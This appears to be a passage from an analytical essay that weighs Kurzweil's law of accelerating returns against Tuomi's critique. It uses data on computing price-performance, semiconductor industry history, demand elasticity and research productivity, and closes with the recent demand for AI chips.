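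This partly supports Kurzweil, since the growth rate did rise over the long run. But a single step up explains the past about as well as continual acceleration does. The two lead to very different forecasts, because the doubling time stays constant after a step but keeps shrinking under a double exponential. The hyperbolic curve also fits the past well but cannot continue, which shows that a good fit to the past doesn't make an extrapolation reliable.

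People have extended the chart several times. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post with a version updated to 2016, repeats the claim that computing per dollar had doubled every year for 30 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found slower growth in a different set of machines. Between 1940 and 2014, instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold about every five years, doubling roughly every 19 months. Between 2000 and 2014 they doubled every 14 to 15 months, so growth in these data was still faster than its long-run average well after the debate.

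Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, has a new chart that runs from Konrad Zuse's Z2 in 1939, at about 0.0000065 calculations per second per dollar, to a Google chip in 2023, at about 130 billion. That is an increase of about 20 quadrillion times in 84 years. The average doubling time is again about 19 months.

### The forecast for 2023

In 2001, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain (2 × 10^16 calculations per second) by about 2023. He was assuming the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. A chip built for neural networks is therefore a fairer test of the forecast than a general-purpose processor.

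The Google chip in Kurzweil's 2024 chart performs 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second per $1,000, about 1/150 of what he had forecast. Adjusting for the roughly 75% rise in general prices between 2001 and 2023 reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 90, or between six and seven doublings.

Newer chips have closed some of the gap. In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Google's TPU v6e of 2024 at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. If a calculation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations, $1,000 buys 4.5 × 10^14 calculations per second, still only 1/44 of the forecast. Computing per dollar would have to double another five and a half times. That would take nine or ten years at the 49 percent annual growth Epoch AI reports for recent AI chips, so the forecast would be met in about 2034.

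Kurzweil could reply that his figure for the brain was deliberately high. If the brain needed only 10^14 calculations per second, the forecast would have been on time. He argued in 2001 that even an error of several powers of ten in his estimate for the brain would move the date by only a few years. But the size of that shift depends on the doubling time. He reckoned that a factor of 100 would move the date by about six years, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. At 49 percent a year, a doubling takes 21 months, and the same factor would move the date by almost 12 years.

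The essay's forecast for supercomputers was also too optimistic. It cited a projection that IBM's Blue Gene would reach 10^15 calculations per second by 2005. According to Nordhaus, the Blue Gene/L of November 2006 had a maximum speed of 2.8 × 10^14, a little over a quarter of that.

### Hardware prices since the mid-2010s

The estimated rate of 49 percent a year has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, which corresponds to a doubling time of 16 to 27 months. For Nvidia's chips, the gain came from performance rising faster than price. The company's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well, so it does about 37 times as much per dollar. Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of about 11 months for these years, well below the range that Epoch AI found.

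General-purpose processors may have improved more slowly still. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites a 2019 AI Impacts estimate that their performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing, in which customers rent machines instead of buying them. They found that the cost of computation fell at its long-run rate until the mid-2010s and more slowly after that. Economists who built hedonic indexes for Intel's processors disagree about whether price declines slowed, which suggests that the measurement problems Tuomi complained of persist.

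All these figures concern hardware, and most cover only its purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, and notes that better software often brings large gains on the same chips. The cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark is a different measure, because a more efficient model lowers it even if chip prices stay the same. It can also move differently from the cost of using the best models. The price of each token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes, has generally fallen, but running the leading models on a benchmark has become more expensive because they do more computing to reach an answer. A rapid fall in the price of a benchmark score is therefore not evidence that hardware has returned to Kurzweil's projected curve.

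## Why chips improved: investment and demand

Whether computing will keep getting cheaper depends on why it has become cheaper so far. Tuomi compared exponential growth to a bank account with a fixed interest rate, where the owner reinvests the interest and the future balance depends only on the present one. A chip industry could grow this way only if it never ran short of customers. Tuomi found that assumption in Moore's 1965 article, in which Moore considered only manufacturing costs and so treated demand as infinite.

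Tuomi accepted that the real industry had come surprisingly close to this. He thought this happened because people outside the industry kept inventing new uses for chips, fast enough to absorb whatever the factories made. Kling's reading, that computing improves in response to demand, covers only half of the argument. Tuomi also held that engineers had developed chips with little regard for what users needed, and that companies had invested more in the technology than they would have if supply and demand had been in balance. So demand rarely steered the technology, but a lack of customers could cut off its funding.

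### The industry's crises

Between 1965 and 1968, chipmakers struggled to find products that could use complex circuits. Each large system needed its own special parts. Moore recalled discussing how to design, make and test several hundred new types of chip a week, in batches of 10 to 100. With the cost of each design spread over so few chips, packing in more components no longer saved money. Packaging also limited the number of wires that could connect a chip to its neighbours.

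Moore wrote in 1979 that the industry had got around these problems, without ever solving them, through two new products, the calculator and the memory chip. Calculators sold in large numbers, and each needed just four chips, which were easy to connect. Memory chips were simple to design, and the same chip suited many customers. The microprocessor later went further, because one standard chip could do many jobs and programmers elsewhere did most of the work of adapting it to each one.

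The next crisis followed a boom in 1983, when, by Moore's account, customers said they would need three times as many chips as Intel had ever thought it could make. The industry built capacity as fast as it could, but demand turned out to be about a third of what customers had predicted. Prices collapsed in late 1984 and 1985. Intel shed a third of its workforce and closed about a dozen factories. It also abandoned the main type of computer memory, where it had led the technology for 15 years. It had a one-megabit chip ready, but mass-producing it would have cost $400 million at a time when nobody was making money.

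This is good evidence for Tuomi's argument, since Intel had the technology to make megabit memories and still could not justify making them. Other companies did make them, though, so buyers lost less than Intel did.

Tuomi also connected the slump with the three and a half years in which Intel's speed ratings did not rise, but the dates do not fit. The ratings stalled in 1982, before the boom, and rose again in the middle of the slump, when Intel launched the 80386 in October 1985. A slump can even improve Kurzweil's measure in the short run, because excess capacity forces prices down. It does damage later, when chipmakers have less money to invest.

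Tuomi credits the IBM PC and Microsoft with rescuing the chip industry in the mid-1980s, and the internet and the Web with creating a new market in the mid-1990s. His account of the 1980s is too simple, because IBM introduced its PC in 1981, before both the boom and the slump. His claim about the internet has better support. Mark Pinto of the chipmaker Agere told a National Academies meeting that communications had grown from 17 percent of a $151 billion chip market in 1995 to 26 percent of a $228 billion market in 2000. By those figures, communications accounted for about 44 percent of the market's growth.

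Tuomi predicted in 2002 that this self-driven growth was about to end. Computing was becoming more than a couple of percent of national economies, so he expected ordinary limits on demand to apply. Chip factories were getting more expensive, with a new one costing $2 billion. He also thought open-source software would weaken the link between Microsoft and Intel, in which each new version of Microsoft's software gave people a reason to buy a faster chip.

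Gordon (2002) reached a similar conclusion a month later. He argued that the investment boom of the late 1990s was unsustainable, and that spending on computer hardware would probably never again grow by more than 30 percent a year for five years in a row. In his view, a growing supply of computing power did not automatically create demand for it.

### Cheaper chips and new products

Kurzweil replied that the new demand that rescued the chip industry was part of the process. Cheaper chips make new kinds of product possible, so he regarded calculators, PCs and the Web as results of falling prices. He added that every period has its special circumstances.

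Tuomi's own paper provides some of the best evidence for this. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, who later founded Intel with Moore, promised to sell Fairchild's chips for much less than they then cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall quickly. Other companies copied the practice. In *No exponential is forever*, Moore (2003) attributed the industry's growth to a unique technology combined with "an extremely elastic market".

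In an elastic market, buyers respond to a price cut by buying so much more that their total spending rises. If the elasticity, e, is constant, then

total spending ∝ price^(1 − e)

With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, spending rises by 41 percent each time the price halves. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with an elasticity of 0.8 it falls by 13 percent. Kurzweil's claim that cheaper computing attracts more investment therefore requires an elasticity above 1. Chips seem to have met that condition for decades, but nothing in the technology guarantees that they will continue to. Gordon thought the share of the economy spent on computing power might fall steadily even as computing power continued to grow explosively.

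Kurzweil's reply is hard to test as he stated it, because he can attribute any new use of chips to lower prices and any slump to special circumstances. But it would fail if prices fell for a decade and total spending did not grow. Tuomi's account would be hard to defend if spending stagnated for a decade or two while chips kept improving at the same rate.

Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) offers another way to describe the disagreement by treating Moore's law as a learning curve, in which costs depend on how much an industry has produced. In the usual version, each doubling of cumulative output lowers the unit cost by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 30, costs fall by 30 percent a year when cumulative output doubles every year, but by only 16 percent a year when it doubles every two years.

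When output grows exponentially, costs fall at a constant percentage rate whether they depend on cumulative production, as on a learning curve, or only on time. A long record of falling prices therefore cannot show whether demand mattered, though how prices respond to a change in the market's growth rate might.

### Growth in chip sales

Tuomi expected the semiconductor industry's growth to speed up if better computing attracted ever more investment. He found that the value of its shipments had grown by an average of 18 percent a year between 1958 and 2002, 10.8 percentage points faster than the US economy, but that this margin was shrinking. Kurzweil answered that 18 percent a year is exponential growth in resources.

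That answer shows growth, but Tuomi's point was about acceleration, and an average over 44 years can hide a slowdown, which probably occurred. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) wrote that the industry's revenue had grown a hundredfold during Intel's existence. Intel was founded in 1968, so that is only about 13 percent a year. Moore thought revenue understated the industry's growth and preferred to count the transistors it shipped. But chipmakers pay for research and factories out of revenue, so revenue is the better measure of resources.

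Kurzweil's model needs only steady exponential growth in spending, but it makes the growth rate of computing proportional to spending, which implies far too large a rise in that rate. A hundredfold rise in chip revenue is roughly twentyfold after inflation, so under the model computing per dollar should have ended up growing about twenty times as fast. In Nordhaus's data, the growth rate did not double after 1980. Chip revenue is only a stand-in for total spending on computing, but the model would fit only if total spending had barely grown.

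Kurzweil also objected to subtracting economic growth, because information technology had caused some of it. He had a point, since the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes a consensus that information technology was the foundation of the American growth resurgence. But the effect on Tuomi's calculation is small. The trade magazine Power Systems Design carried an estimate that Moore's law added one percentage point a year to real growth between 1995 and 2011. Adding a point back for the whole period would raise Tuomi's margin only from 10.8 to 11.8.

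Much of what Tuomi subtracted was also inflation. His two figures differ by 7.2 percent a year, roughly twice the real growth rate of the US economy in those decades. Companies can't hire more engineers if their revenue only keeps pace with inflation. Engineers' wages tend to rise with the economy, so subtracting some of the real growth is justified too.

In any case, the industry could not have kept growing 10.8 percentage points a year faster than the economy indefinitely. Moore put the industry's annual revenue in 2003 at more than $200 billion, equal to nearly 2 percent of the US economy. At that pace, it would have been as large as the US economy in about 40 years.

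### Which changes count

Tuomi also objected more generally to talk of accelerating change, because any measured "speed of change" depends on which changes one counts, and there is no neutral way to choose them. A list of mostly computing milestones will show acceleration, but one that gives more weight to railways, clean water and electric light may not. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already used a different standard against Kurzweil in *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002). He counted progress that affected human life, and thought it had been faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth.

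Kurzweil replied that his law concerns only the capacity and price-performance of information technologies. This narrower claim is enough for a hardware forecast, and it mostly answers the objection because one can measure calculations per dollar without deciding whether the telephone mattered more than the railway.

A law that covers only information technologies is narrower than the one Kurzweil had been defending. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that technological change itself is at least exponential, and his examples included miniaturisation and parts of biotechnology. The history of life, which his 2001 essay relied on, is not evidence for the narrower law. Kurzweil is also loose about what counts as exponential. MIRI cites his chart of the cost-performance of internet service providers as an example.

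### Researchers and targets

Later research offers a more direct test of whether chip progress feeds itself. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

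This fits poorly with Kurzweil's expectation that better computers would help engineers design the next ones faster. By the 2010s chip designers had far more computing power than their predecessors, yet each contributed far less to the percentage growth rate. Better tools presumably helped, but the work grew more difficult faster than the tools improved.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the 2017 version of the study, argues that the findings are unsurprising. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. Measured by density added, each researcher had become enormously more productive. This is a fair objection to treating constant percentage growth as normal, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, who expects growth to be at least that fast.

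Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth came from large increases in research effort, which offset falling research productivity. This fits Tuomi's account better than Kurzweil's. The number of researchers and the industry's inflation-adjusted revenue both grew about twentyfold over roughly the same decades, as one would expect if a growing market paid for the research. To sustain the pace, the number of researchers would have to keep growing by about 7 percent a year. No workforce can grow that fast indefinitely, so progress would eventually slow unless machines took over much of the research, as Kurzweil expects them to.

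Another explanation is that Moore's law became a target, and companies met it because they feared their competitors would. Tuomi rejected the idea that such a self-fulfilling prophecy had driven the industry, but it has some merit. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), chipmakers expected much of their future technology to come from suppliers of equipment and materials, and a shared timetable would help all these companies have their parts ready at the same time.

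In the late 1990s, the committee behind the industry's roadmap shortened its doubling time from three years to two, which raised the implied annual fall in the price of processing from 21 to 29 percent. The National Academies report attributes the change partly to technical ability and partly to competitive pressure. The pace was therefore to some extent a decision, but the roadmap's failed clock-speed forecasts showed that publishing a target did not make it technically possible.

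### Demand from artificial intelligence

Data centres for artificial intelligence have since become a major new source of demand for chips, and both men could cite them as support. Chipmakers developed graphics processors largely for computer games, and researchers elsewhere found that they were also good at training neural networks. In 2012, a team at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train an influential image-recognition network. This is the kind of outside invention that Tuomi described. But the cards were useful only because they already provided so much computing for so little money, as Kurzweil would stress.

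The boom is a better test of whether extra spending makes chips improve faster, and so far there is little sign that it does. By Epoch AI's estimate, computing per dollar on AI chips has grown more slowly than Nordhaus found for computers after 1980. It may be too early to tell, since chips take years to develop and much of the spending is recent. For now, strong demand may even be slowing the growth in computing per dollar, because buyers competing for scarce chips let sellers charge more. In 1985, by contrast, chipmakers had more chips than buyers wanted.
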